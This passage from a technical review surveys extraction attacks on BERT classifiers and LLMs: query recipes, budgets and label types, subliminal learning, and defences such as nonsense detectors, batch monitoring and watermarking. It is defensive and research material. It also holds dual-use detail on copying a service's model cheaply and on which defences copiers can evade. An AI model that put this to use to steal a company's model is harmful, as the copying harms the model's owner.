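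The two sides also apply different standards. Tang and colleagues used a lenient test, looking for any reliable sign of transfer across many training settings. Much of their strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. A detectable effect may not require a shared start, even if a large one usually does.

Part of the disagreement is about which property of the numbers carries the signal. Hadley and Gultepe point to earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, which suggests that it lies in fine detail. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. These sequences retained 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical models in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. So in some models, much of the transfer seems to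 come from a simple difference in frequency, which a student with other weights might also respond to.

Transfer with soft labels is closer to model extraction. Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full next-word probabilities, and students that shared the teacher's model then had no consistent advantage. The teacher's preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The full probabilities cover animal names even when no animal appears in the text. In one version, the students trained only on the teacher's most probable words at each position. When animal names were removed from those words, transfer from one Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished, but some remained between identical models.

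These results fit the earlier suggestion that shared weights matter less when the teacher's outputs refer directly to what the student learns, as a victim's labels do. If so, even the strictest result about ghost outputs is compatible with copying BERT with XLNet. This is an inference, however, because the 2026 papers study digit images and animal preferences, not the extraction of BERT classifiers.

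The effects in small networks and language models may have different causes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the language-model effect to a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a network's internal activations. An equivalent test on digit classifiers, which trained only the student's bias terms, left accuracy near 10%, so a steering vector does not explain the effect there. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links the language-model effect to low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices trained in place of the full weights. If the effect depended on these adapters, it would be less relevant to BERT, whose fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, but Tang and colleagues also found transfer in Pythia with full fine-tuning.

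### From one step to many

The theorem covers a single small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many. After the first step, the student's gradients are computed at new weights, and the proof doesn't ensure that later steps still point towards the teacher. Zhang and Chen found that students learned more as the teacher moved further from its starting point, until it moved so far that the linear approximation broke down and the students learned less.

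In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran a digit experiment like the one with ghost outputs. At every training step, they compared the direction that would best match the teacher on noise with the direction that would best improve the student's digit classification. The two directions had a positive inner product on 78% of steps but were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075. Students reached an average accuracy of 55.28% over 100 runs.

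To test whether this slight alignment mattered, they removed the helpful component from each update whenever it was positive. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, which is chance, yet the students matched the teacher's outputs on noise as closely as before. So students that fit the same answers to nonsense equally well can differ in whether they learn to classify real inputs, depending on the path their weights take during training.

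Li and colleagues propose an explanation for why weak alignment adds up. They split each change in a real prediction into a part that always helps with the teacher's task, a part caused by the drift of the gradients, and interference from other training examples. They argue that the drift and interference behave like noise and average out over many steps, while the helpful part accumulates. In their experiment, the alignment was noisy but persistently positive, as this explanation predicts. But they assume rather than prove that the noise averages to zero, and their argument relies on gradients that change slowly during training.

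No comparable measurements exist for a BERT surrogate trained on random words. The theory therefore does not explain why sentiment copies stop improving at about 90% accuracy, or why training on random words failed altogether on BoolQ. Its guarantee that the first step does not point away from the victim is compatible with both results. A direct test would measure, throughout training, how well the updates from each query recipe align with the gradient on real labelled text, and check whether better-aligned recipes produce more accurate surrogates.

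## Random queries against natural-text pools on small budgets

The surrogates that labelled real sentences well after seeing only random words were trained on at least tens of thousands of answers. A copier who wants to stay within a free allowance or avoid attention may get only a few hundred. Researchers studying such small budgets have mostly taken their queries from a natural-text pool, a collection of unaltered real sentences, and looked for ways to pick the most useful ones.

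Papers on small-budget extraction report little about random-word queries. *MeaeQ* states in a footnote that such queries did not work well, but it gives no figures, task or budget for that test. The smallest random-word budget for which Krishna and colleagues report a surrogate is 6,735 queries, on SST-2.

### Choosing sentences from Wikipedia

*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) borrows active learning, a technique in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled. The paper's program first sends the victim a random batch from the pool and trains a surrogate on the answers. It then runs the surrogate over the whole pool and uses the predictions to choose the next batch, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. Running the surrogate doesn't use any of the query budget. The same six researchers published a method called ActiveThief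 in 2020, which later papers use as the standard comparison.

One common rule picks the sentences about which the surrogate is least certain, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k g'_T(x)_k \log g'_T(x)_k .$$

Entropy is zero when the surrogate gives one class all the probability and highest when it gives every class the same.

Pal and colleagues report that, with 30,000 chosen queries and hard labels, their text surrogates agreed with the victims 2.11 times as often, on average, as surrogates trained on uniform noise. This is limited evidence about the RANDOM recipe, because uniform noise gives every possible input the same chance, whereas the sentiment recipe from 2019 draws only common words, which made better queries.

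*MeaeQ* describes a method that selects all its queries before sending any. It begins with a relevance filter, a BART-large network already fine-tuned on MNLI. The network receives a Wikipedia sentence as the premise and a short description of the victim's task, such as "This is a movie review," as the hypothesis. The filter keeps the sentence if the network gives "entailment" a probability of at least 0.95. The attacker can write the task description from what the company running the victim model tells its customers.

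The program then removes near-duplicates. The same network turns each remaining sentence into a vector, and the k-means algorithm groups the vectors into clusters, one for each query the budget allows. The program sends only the sentence closest to the centre of each cluster.

The researchers tested this on classifiers for four tasks: SST-2 and AG News, both introduced earlier; IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative; and hate speech detection. Victims and surrogates were all BERT-base, and the victims returned only hard labels. The table gives each surrogate's agreement with its victim, averaged over ten runs.

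| Task | Queries | Random Wikipedia sentences | Most uncertain sentences | Filtered and clustered sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| SST-2 | 536 | 78.6% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| IMDB | 320 | 63.2% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
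| AG News | 960 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

Filtering and clustering performed best in every comparison here, but by how much is uncertain. Drawing random sentences in several rounds instead of one should not change the kind of sentence chosen, yet with the smallest budgets it raised agreement from 67.8% to 73.9% on SST-2 and from 75.9% to 81.1% on AG News. Filtering and clustering outperformed this multi-round sampling by less than a percentage point on AG News. The researchers suggest that selection helps little there because many Wikipedia articles already resemble news.

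*MeaeQ* describes the random baseline as sampling real sentences, but one printed example is about a song that "peaked at number imperial", and another has Pokémon joining the Manhattan Project. These look like perturbed Wikipedia queries from the 2019 recipe, which replaces rare words at random. The printed examples of filtered sentences are intact. If the whole baseline was like this, some of the gap between the columns comes from damaged sentences rather than poor selection.

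### When nearly every answer is the same

The hate speech surrogates learned essentially nothing because the labels on their training queries were so unbalanced. When the researchers sampled Wikipedia at random, one label outnumbered the other by as much as 30 to 1, and at that ratio 191 queries include about six examples of the rarer label. All ten surrogates had the same scores, 50.0% accuracy and 45.2% agreement, which is what happens when a surrogate gives every test sentence the same label.

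Sentiment is less prone to this problem. A sentiment classifier must label every sentence positive or negative, even a neutral one, and its answers will usually include plenty of both. Hate speech detection is more difficult to query this way because hardly any Wikipedia sentences contain hate speech. Random words would probably work no better, since a string of common words will rarely be classified as hateful. The four tasks from 2019 did not include hate speech detection.

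The relevance filter helps by finding the rare sentences that the classifier might label differently from the rest. For hate speech, it picked out passages on antisemitism, fascism and racial prejudice. Most of these describe hatred without expressing it, but they evidently get more informative answers than articles on songs and ships. Choosing uncertain sentences also works once there are enough rounds to learn from. With this method, agreement on hate speech rose from 53.2% with 191 queries to 78.7% with 574, while agreement with random sampling barely changed.

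When the researchers removed the method's relevance filter, SST-2 results got worse at every budget they tried. Removing the clustering step mattered less as the budget grew, because a large budget covers most of the filtered sentences anyway.

### A few thousand perturbed Wikipedia queries

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used the WIKI generator with similarly small budgets, but with soft labels. They copied victims built on six different encoders, starting each surrogate from its victim's encoder. The smaller budget was twice the length of the embedding, or 1,536 queries for BERT-base, and the larger was a tenth of the victim's training set. They trained each surrogate by fine-tuning and then recalculated its output layer by least squares. This hybrid attack reuses the answers already collected, so it needs no more queries. These are the accuracies for BERT-base:

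| Task | Victim | 1,536 queries, fine-tuned | 1,536 queries, hybrid | Tenth of training set, fine-tuned | Tenth of training set, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 87.3% | 85.0% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| AG News | 95.5% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| MNLI | 84.6% | 37.5% | 36.6% | 70.6% | 70.2% |

On SST-2, 1,536 queries were enough to train a surrogate with accuracy within about five points of the victim's, and quadrupling the budget added little. On MNLI, a surrogate trained with the same number of queries scored barely above the one-third expected from guessing. Surrogates built on other encoders did no better, with accuracies from 32.0% to 37.1%. With 39,270 queries, five of the six surrogates reached between 60.7% and 70.9%, but the one that started from ALBERT reached only 40.6%.

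Extraction probably failed on MNLI because the surrogate has to learn to compare two texts, and 1,536 examples are too few for that. Sentiment is easier to learn, as the tests with frozen encoders also suggested. Unbalanced labels are an unlikely cause of the failure, because pairs built this way received balanced labels in 2019.

The choice of encoder also matters more when queries are scarce. With the smaller budget on SST-2, accuracy ranged from 75.6% for the four-layer BERT-small (whose budget was 1,024 queries) to 90.4% for RoBERTa-base. With a tenth of the training set, the range narrowed to 81.5%–91.4%.

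The hybrid attack adds little. At the larger budget, it raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across all 18 combinations of encoder and task, and by at most 3.0 points. At the smaller budget, it lowered accuracy in 10 of the 18, including a drop from 90.1% to 81.1% for RoBERTa-base on AG News. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues suggest that after so few queries the surrogate's encoder still differs too much from the victim's for the calculation to help. Least squares also has to fit 769 unknowns for a two-class BERT-base model, so with 1,536 answers it can average out little of the error.

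### Text from the victim's field and from elsewhere

A copier might have a better query pool than Wikipedia, such as text from the same source as the victim's training data. Chen and colleagues split each task's data in half, trained the victim on one half and queried it with the unlabeled text from the other. The surrogates were nearly as accurate as the victims or slightly more accurate, so a copier with such text does not need the victim's own training text.

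They also drew queries from Amazon reviews and news articles, as He and colleagues had. The two papers share two authors and most of their figures for these pools, so they amount to one set of experiments. The table shows the results at a budget of 0.1x.

| Task | Queries at 0.1x | Victim | Reviews as queries | News as queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog topics | 710 | 97.1% | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| AG News, small version | 1,166 | 80.0% | 50.9% | 61.7% |
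| Trustpilot reviews | 2,214 | 85.5% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| AG News, full version | 11,200 | 94.5% | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 52,000 | 95.6% | 92.4% | 88.2% |

Query budgets are set as multiples of the training set's size, so "0.1x" is a small budget for blog posts and a large one for Yelp. The copies that failed or did badly were all trained on fewer than about 1,200 queries, and they came from two tasks that sort text by topic. On Trustpilot, where reviews are scored for sentiment on a five-point scale, about 2,200 news articles trained a copy nearly as well as the same number of reviews.

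With a few hundred queries, the source of the text matters a lot, even for sentiment. *MeaeQ* includes a test on the IMDB classifier with sentences drawn at random from three pools. With 120 queries, agreement was 53.4% for Wikipedia, 70.8% for SST-2's film reviews and 75.5% for the victim's own training reviews. With 800 queries, the figures were 66.8%, 77.4% and 85.6%. Filtering and clustering the Wikipedia sentences gave 65.3% with 120 queries, still below the random SST-2 sentences, but 79.9% with 320 queries, compared with 76.5% for SST-2.

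### How much the copier's own data explains

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, argue that a copier often gains only labels from the victim. They gave copiers different shares of the victim's real training inputs, from none to half, and filled the rest of a 1x budget with other queries. On MNLI, the victim was a BERT-base classifier that returned soft labels, and the other queries were random strings of letters, random words or Wikipedia sentences.

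Even with no real data, most kinds of query trained surrogates that did much better than guessing. Strings of letters did far worse than random words or Wikipedia sentences. This supports the idea that random-word queries work because each word has a meaning that the encoder already represents, which most strings of letters lack. As the share of real data grew, the extra queries made less difference, and eventually almost none.

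A copier with 10% of MNLI's training inputs, or about 39,270 pairs, and no other queries reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with the victim's 83.6%. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues sent the same number of WIKI pairs to a BERT-base victim, also with soft labels, and reached 70.6%. The real MNLI pairs did about seven points better in this comparison, which is one of the closest available between separate studies, although the two victims differed slightly.

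Shafran and colleagues then replaced the victim's soft labels with its hard labels, and then with the dataset's true labels. For a copier with real data, all three gave almost the same accuracy, and the surrogates did not learn faster from the victim's probabilities. The paper calls the victim a labelling oracle because it saves the copier the work of labelling while its probabilities add almost nothing beyond the label. Soft labels did help somewhat when the copier had little real data and the other queries were very different from it, which is the situation of someone who sends only random words.

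They also altered the victim to test how much unusual queries reveal. The altered victim returned a false but consistent prediction whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. In most settings, this lowered the copy's accuracy to about the level the copier could reach with its real data alone, or below it. The effect was weaker in some MNLI tests with random words and Wikipedia sentences, which the researchers attribute to the similarity between these queries and MNLI's own text. So MNLI fits their thesis less well than the image tasks do.

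Their argument about cost is also weaker for text. They point out that a copier with real data could pay people to label it instead of querying the model, and they put the price of an image label at about 4 cents through Amazon's labelling service. A sentiment query to Google costs a tenth of a cent. Sentence labels may be cheaper than image labels, but a person would have to label about 40 sentences for 4 cents to match Google's price.

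### Query sources for large language models

The chat-model benchmark in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* covers six attacks, none of which uses random words. The victim is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the surrogate is an 8-billion-parameter one, and the budget is usually 1,000 queries. Four of the attacks take their queries from a pool of twelve public datasets, which include real chatbot conversations, mathematics problems, trivia and science questions. A fifth, Model Leeching, inserts questions from the pool into prompt templates. The sixth, QEDKS, expands a few seed questions with templates and follow-up questions.

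More queries did not reliably produce better surrogates in this setting. The researchers varied the budget from 100 to 10,000 queries for four of the attacks. As the budget grew, the surrogates' average accuracy on general tests stayed about the same for one attack, rose slightly for another and fell for the two that construct their own queries. These surrogates could already follow instructions before they saw any answer from the victim, so the effect of budget on their accuracy is not comparable with its effect on a BERT surrogate that starts with an untrained output layer.

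The benchmark does not include a victim that sorts text into fixed classes, but *MeaeQ* tests one, a hate speech detector built on ChatGPT. The choice of sentences mattered about as much for this detector as for BERT. The RoBERTa-Large surrogate reached 79.5% accuracy with filtered and clustered sentences but only 64.4% with randomly chosen ones. All of these sentences came from Wikipedia, and neither study tests random words on a classifier built on a large language model, so it remains unclear whether the 2019 result extends to such classifiers.

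### Comparing the studies

The disagreement over random words is mostly about budget. On SST-2, 201 filtered and clustered sentences gave a surrogate with an average accuracy of 81.0%, while Krishna and colleagues needed more than 6,735 random-word queries, over 30 times as many, to do as well. The surrogate trained on sentences also used a smaller encoder and hard labels. But the random-word surrogate reached 90.1% at 1x, which is higher than any SST-2 average that *MeaeQ* reports for its three smallest budgets. For this task, a copier has good reason to select queries carefully if limited to 200, but little reason if able to spend $62 on them.

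Random sampling fails on hate speech because one label almost never appears, so a larger budget helps only by bringing in more examples of that label. On MNLI, the surrogate needs many thousands of pairs even when the labels are balanced from the start. An attacker who gets the same label for nearly every query should therefore change the queries, but if the labels are well mixed, the attacker may only need more queries.

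The effect of label type is harder to judge at small budgets. BERT-base copies of AG News classifiers were 87.6% accurate with 1,536 WIKI queries and soft labels, and averaged 80.6% with 960 Wikipedia sentences and hard labels. The second set-up had fewer queries, a different victim and ten passes over the data instead of three, any of which could account for part of the gap. *MeaeQ* averages ten runs, and with 201 random sentences the standard deviation on SST-2 was 7.7 points. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues report one figure per setting without a spread, so a difference of a few points between their small-budget results could easily be chance.

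## How victims, people and detectors respond to nonsense queries

A victim model's answer to a nonsense query might reflect what it learned about the task, or just random effects of one training run. To find out which, Krishna and colleagues gave the same queries to several victims, then gave some of the queries to people. They also tested whether a company could recognise nonsense queries and withhold useful answers.

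### Five victims with different random seeds

Krishna and colleagues trained five SQuAD victims from different random seeds, and each scored between 90 and 90.5 F1 on real questions. The victims' average agreement with one another was 96.9 F1 on training questions, 90.4 on development questions, 53.0 on WIKI queries and 41.2 on RANDOM queries.

Even so, the average agreement of 41.2 F1 suggests that the victims, whatever their seed, share some rules for choosing an answer even in a paragraph of random words. Two models that picked short stretches of a long paragraph at random would seldom overlap. Agreement varied widely between queries. On some, all five victims gave the same answer, and on others no two answers overlapped.

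Models trained on MNLI show a similar pattern. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times, changing only the output layer's starting values and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on real pairs, and any two models gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. But on pairs that swap subject and object, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Those pairs are ordinary English, so a model's answers can depend on its seed even when the input makes sense.

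A single model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer may be arbitrary. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) damaged real inputs in nine ways, for example by sorting the words alphabetically or replacing the less important half with random ones. Paid workers judged between 80% and 100% of the damaged inputs meaningless, depending on the method. RoBERTa-base still gave its chosen label an average probability of 94.6% on damaged MNLI pairs, compared with 98.3% on intact ones, and 99.1% on damaged SST-2 sentences, compared with 99.8% on intact ones.

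### Why agreed answers make better training data

Krishna and colleagues next tested whether the queries on which victims agree are more useful for copying. They sorted the queries in each 10x SQuAD pool, RANDOM and WIKI, by how well the five victims agreed on them, then trained surrogates on subsets of various sizes. The subsets with the highest agreement always trained better surrogates than random subsets of the same size, and those with the lowest agreement did worst. The gap between the highest and lowest was especially large for small subsets.

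A likely reason is that the five victims share only their training data and starting encoder. When they all choose the same words, they are probably following a rule that they all learned, and a surrogate that learns this rule can apply it to real questions. When they give five different answers, the answer the copier receives depends on one model's seed. Learning to reproduce that answer helps little with real questions, on which the victims mostly agree.

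Krishna and Papernot suggest that agreement between victims is a sign that a query resembles real data. They also describe the best queries as those the victim is likely to classify "with confidence", but the experiment measured agreement rather than confidence, and a single model can be confident about almost any input.

A copier cannot normally select queries this way, because a service gives access to only one model and training more victims would require the company's data. The copier would also have to pay for answers to a large pool of queries and then discard most of them. Selecting 87,599 SQuAD queries from the 10x pool, for instance, would mean paying for 875,990. Krishna and colleagues propose measuring agreement between surrogates instead, but leave this to future work.

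### What people make of the queries

Some of the queries that victims answer unanimously may be less meaningless than they look, since each question is made of words from its paragraph. Krishna and colleagues therefore recruited fifteen English-speaking graduate students who did not know the purpose of the research. Three students answered each of the five sets of twenty questions. In the table, the reference is the official answer for real questions and the victims' unanimous answer for nonsense questions.

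| Questions | Exact match with the reference | F1 with the reference | F1 between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD | 77% | 85 | 93 |
| WIKI, victims unanimous | 23% | 33 | 45 |
| RANDOM, victims unanimous | 22% | 32 | 30 |

In interviews, the annotators said they had looked for words that the question shared with the paragraph and used them to pick a name or other entity as the answer. This is close to the simple rule that may explain why the SQuAD recipes work, and it presumably accounts for some of the matches. For example, a person could plausibly choose "Ottoman forces" for the jumbled question about proximity. But it's hard to see how a reader would arrive at the victim's answer to the RANDOM question "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?", which was "Alumni terrestrial the of of roads Kashyap".

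On WIKI queries, the annotators agreed with one another more than with the victim models. The annotators may have shared a way of reading the questions that the victims did not use.

The other two sets contained queries on which no two victims' answers overlapped. Annotators agreed less on these, with 25.5 F1 for WIKI and 11.7 for RANDOM. So people who had never trained on SQuAD also tended to disagree on the queries that the victims disagreed on. This fits the suggestion that high-agreement queries are closer to real questions, but it doesn't show that they are useful for that reason.

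These results are imprecise because each set had only twenty questions. Three people answered each question, so each percentage in the table comes from sixty answers. Of these, 14 matched the victims' answers for WIKI and 13 for RANDOM, a difference of one answer. If the sixty answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for WIKI would be about 14% to 35%, but the real uncertainty is greater because the three people answered the same questions. For real questions, 46 of the sixty answers matched, and the gap between real and nonsense questions is much too large to be chance.

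The study also covered only one task, in which matching the victim means choosing the same stretch of words from a whole paragraph. Gupta and colleagues tested people on MNLI, which has only three possible answers. They asked paid workers to reconstruct 450 damaged inputs as well as they could and then label them. The workers chose the correct label 35% of the time, barely above the one-third expected from guessing, compared with 77% for intact pairs. RoBERTa-base kept its original label on 79.4% of pairs whose hypothesis had been shuffled. The workers' 35% and the model's 79.4% are not strictly comparable, because the workers saw all nine kinds of damage and were scored against the correct label, while the model was scored against its own earlier answer. Still, the model was using information in the words that people could not easily use. Human labellers of artificial handwritten digits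 had already met this difficulty in 1992.

### A trained nonsense detector

A company could try to recognise nonsense queries before answering them. Krishna and colleagues built a nonsense detector for MNLI and another for SQuAD. They labelled the task's original examples "real" and WIKI queries "fake", then trained a classifier to distinguish the two using the victim's last-layer vectors and logits. The service would return a random output for any query the detector flagged, so the copier would learn nothing from it. They call this defence "membership classification", after a technique for finding out whether a model was trained on a particular record.

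The table gives the detectors' accuracy. The shuffled inputs are real examples with their words in random order.

| Information used | MNLI, WIKI | MNLI, RANDOM | MNLI, shuffled | SQuAD, WIKI | SQuAD, RANDOM | SQuAD, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors and logits | 99.3% | 99.1% | 87.4% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Vectors only | 99.2% | 99.1% | 88.9% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Logits only | 90.7% | 91.2% | 82.3% | 81.5% | 84.7% | 82.0% |

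The detectors recognised RANDOM queries as reliably as WIKI ones, although they were trained only on WIKI. Most of the useful information is in the vectors, and adding the logits makes little difference.

The lower score on shuffled MNLI pairs suggests that this detector partly learned to recognise the source of the words. Its fake examples all came from Wikipedia and its real ones did not, so vocabulary alone could often separate them. Shuffled pairs contain the same words as real pairs, so the detector can distinguish them only by word order. On SQuAD, where the real paragraphs also come from Wikipedia, accuracy on shuffled inputs stayed above 99%.

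Even 99% accuracy could be too low for a public service. Suppose a detector catches 99% of nonsense queries and wrongly flags 1% of real ones, and that one query in a thousand is nonsense. Out of 100,000 queries, it would flag 99 of the 100 nonsense queries along with 999 real ones. If the service gave random answers to flagged queries, about ten real queries would get one for every nonsense query caught.

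Honest customers may also send text unlike the victim's training data, which a detector could mistake for an attack. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for tasks where real queries are hard to collect, such as MNLI and question answering. They add that a detector trained on one kind of nonsense may miss other kinds.

Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base with an extra label for invalid inputs so that the classifier could detect them. On MNLI, it recognised 97.1% of damaged inputs, but its accuracy on intact pairs fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. Rejecting inputs whose highest class probability fell below a threshold caught only 58.0% of the damaged inputs.

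### Overlapping embeddings

Krishna and colleagues' detectors used embeddings to separate real from fake almost perfectly. This seems to conflict with the findings of Keskar and colleagues, who saw overlapping distances for gibberish and real MNLI pairs and concluded that telling real from fake is difficult "by embeddings alone".

Both findings can be correct because they come from different measurements. Keskar and colleagues combined RoBERTa's last-layer vectors for each input into one vector by taking the largest value in each position. They reduced that vector to a single number, its inner-product distance to the nearest training example, and plotted a histogram for each group. A trained classifier can instead use every entry of the vector and learn which combination best separates the groups.

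A small example shows how the histograms can overlap completely while a classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose the nearest training example has the vector $(1, 1)$, a real input has $(3, 1)$ and a gibberish input has $(1, 3)$. The inner products are

$$1\times 3 + 1\times 1 = 4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1\times 1 + 1\times 3 = 4,$$

so both inputs fall in the same bar of the histogram. But a classifier that checks whether the first entry is larger than the second tells them apart.

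In real encoders, a few dimensions can dominate measures of this kind. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, compared word vectors by cosine similarity, which is the inner product after scaling each vector to length 1. When they removed the three most influential of the 768 dimensions in RoBERTa's last layer, the recalculated similarities explained only 30% of the variation in the original ones. The dimensions that dominated the similarities were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions. This result may not apply directly to the test by Keskar and colleagues, who used a different measure on vectors for whole inputs, but it shows how a distance can miss most of what a vector contains.

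Keskar and colleagues also examined a different network, a pretrained RoBERTa with no task training, while the detectors took vectors as input from a BERT victim fine-tuned on the task. Fine-tuning could have made nonsense easier to recognise. Training a detector on the RoBERTa vectors would show whether it did.

The detector results also weaken the idea that this overlap helps explain why attackers can copy a model using gibberish, because a victim model can give useful answers even to queries that are easy to recognise as nonsense.

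### A victim that can decline to answer

A victim might reject nonsense without a separate detector if its task lets it decline to answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds more than 50,000 questions that the given paragraph does not answer. People wrote these questions to look answerable, and a model should label them "unanswerable". Krishna and colleagues trained a BERT-large victim on SQuAD 2.0 and then tried to copy it.

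The victim returned no answer for 97.2% of RANDOM queries and 78.6% of WIKI queries, although it had never trained on jumbled text. The copier therefore received 28 answers from the paragraph per 1,000 RANDOM queries and 214 per 1,000 WIKI queries. The table shows F1 on real questions.

| Model | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 78.8 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
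| RANDOM surrogate | 70.9 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| WIKI surrogate | 61.1 | 67.6 | 64.3 |

The RANDOM surrogate is nearly useless. It scores slightly lower overall than a program that always declined to answer, which would get about 50 F1 because about half of the test questions are unanswerable. On the original SQuAD, the RANDOM surrogate reached 79.1 F1. The WIKI surrogate does much better on answerable questions, but is still 14.5 points behind the victim.

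The same imbalance made random sampling fail on hate speech, where nearly every query received the same label. Here it protects the company, but Krishna and colleagues expect the extra label to slow copying rather than stop it, partly because a copier can easily see that the victim is declining to answer.

### Monitoring traffic and watermarking answers

Instead of judging each query separately, a company can check whether a whole batch looks unusual. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare batches of 1,500 queries with past traffic known to be honest. They turn each query into a vector and calculate

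$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \text{mean } k(x,x') + \text{mean } k(y,y') - 2\,\text{mean } k(x,y),$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two vectors, $x$ and $x'$ are different queries from the past traffic, and $y$ and $y'$ are different queries from the new batch. The result averages zero if both sets come from the same source, and it grows as queries resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. The company raises an alarm when the value exceeds a threshold set by comparing honest batches with one another.

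Liu and colleagues tested this detector on queries from four extraction methods, including the one from 2019. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest batches and caught every batch that contained only attack queries. It caught 93.7% of batches when 10% of the queries were attacks, and 59.0% when 5% were. Queries based on WikiText were among the harder ones to detect in small proportions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to their similarity in meaning to real task inputs.

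The low false alarm rate may not hold for a company with varied customers. In most tests, the honest traffic came from the victim's own task data, and the method compared new honest batches with others from the same source. A new customer who sends unfamiliar text could look like an attacker, which is the same weakness that limits the nonsense detector.

Watermarking aims to identify a copied model after the copy has been made. *DAWN* (2019), by Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, describes a service that deliberately answers under 0.5% of queries wrongly and records those answers. A surrogate trained on the service's answers tends to memorise the wrong ones, so the company can later test a suspected copy for them. Krishna and colleagues tried this on 0.1% of WIKI queries for MNLI. The watermarked surrogate reproduced 52.8% of the planted answers, compared with 2.8% for a surrogate without the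 watermark, and their accuracies on real pairs were 77.3% and 77.8% respectively. On SQuAD, the watermarked surrogate reproduced 5.7% of the planted answers exactly after three passes over the data and 74.7% after ten.

A watermark cannot prevent copying because, as *Let Them Steal* (2026) points out, the surrogate already exists by the time anyone detects the mark. The company must also be able to query the suspected copy, so watermarking does not protect against someone who keeps the surrogate private. *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP* (2022), which proposes another scheme for text classifiers, acknowledges that detection may also fail when the copier sends only a few queries. Krishna and colleagues judge both watermarking and their nonsense detector effective against naive copiers but not against those who expect such defences.

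## Why synthesized queries failed with human labellers but work on these services

Researchers trained networks on program-generated inputs long before anyone sent random words to BERT. Learning theorists call a request for the label of such an input a membership query. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (1990), Baum and Lang trained small networks this way, using labels from another program, and got excellent results. Two years later they tried the method on handwritten digits with human labellers, and it failed. People can't reliably label random-word queries either, but those queries still train good copies of BERT classifiers.

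### Finding a boundary by bisection

In most of the 1990 experiments, the target was a network with one layer of hidden units. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on which side of a flat boundary (a hyperplane) the input falls. Fitting such a network to labelled examples alone is NP-hard even with two hidden units, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

Queries let the learner find the hyperplanes one at a time. It starts with a positive and a negative example from its training set. Because their labels differ, at least one hyperplane must cross the line between them. The learner queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. After $b$ queries, it has located a crossing point to within $2^{-b}$ of the line's length. If each input consists of $n$ numbers, $n$ points on the hyperplane are enough to calculate its weights, so the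 learner moves the first point slightly in different directions and searches for the hyperplane again each time.

Suppose the boundary lies 0.6 of the way from the positive example to the negative one. Queries at 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625 return positive, negative, negative and positive, so the boundary is between 0.5625 and 0.625. Now suppose the labeller wrongly answers "negative" at 0.5. The learner discards the half that contains the boundary, gets "positive" for every later query, and settles on 0.5 no matter how many more queries it sends.

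The method worked well when the answers were reliable. Baum and Lang tested it on random target networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units. In each of five trials, it found at least 197 of the 200 hyperplanes, and the finished networks were at least 98% accurate on new inputs. On smaller targets, the query method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while ordinary training stalled at 90% accuracy on the training data after 150 hours of computing.

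At ten queries per point, the method needs about 2,000 queries to find one hyperplane in a 200-input network, and about 400,000 to find 200 hyperplanes. This was practical in these experiments because a program computed every label. The abstract of Baum's 1991 paper, *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, nevertheless suggests that for most problems of interest a learner could ask a human expert to answer its queries.

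### The blur between a 5 and a 7

Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that, with the digits, the algorithm typically generated something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people labelled these images very inconsistently. They add that psychologists had found this to be normal, since people are seldom consistent about exactly where a concept ends.

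Bisection makes this weakness especially damaging because each answer moves the next query closer to the boundary, where people are least sure. One wrong answer can invalidate the rest of the search.

Angluin and colleagues responded by changing the theory. In one of their models, the labeller may answer "I don't know", and the learner may then give that input any classification, since nobody could identify the blurred input anyway. In a harder model, the labeller may give wrong answers. Asking again doesn't help in either model, because the labeller always repeats its first answer.

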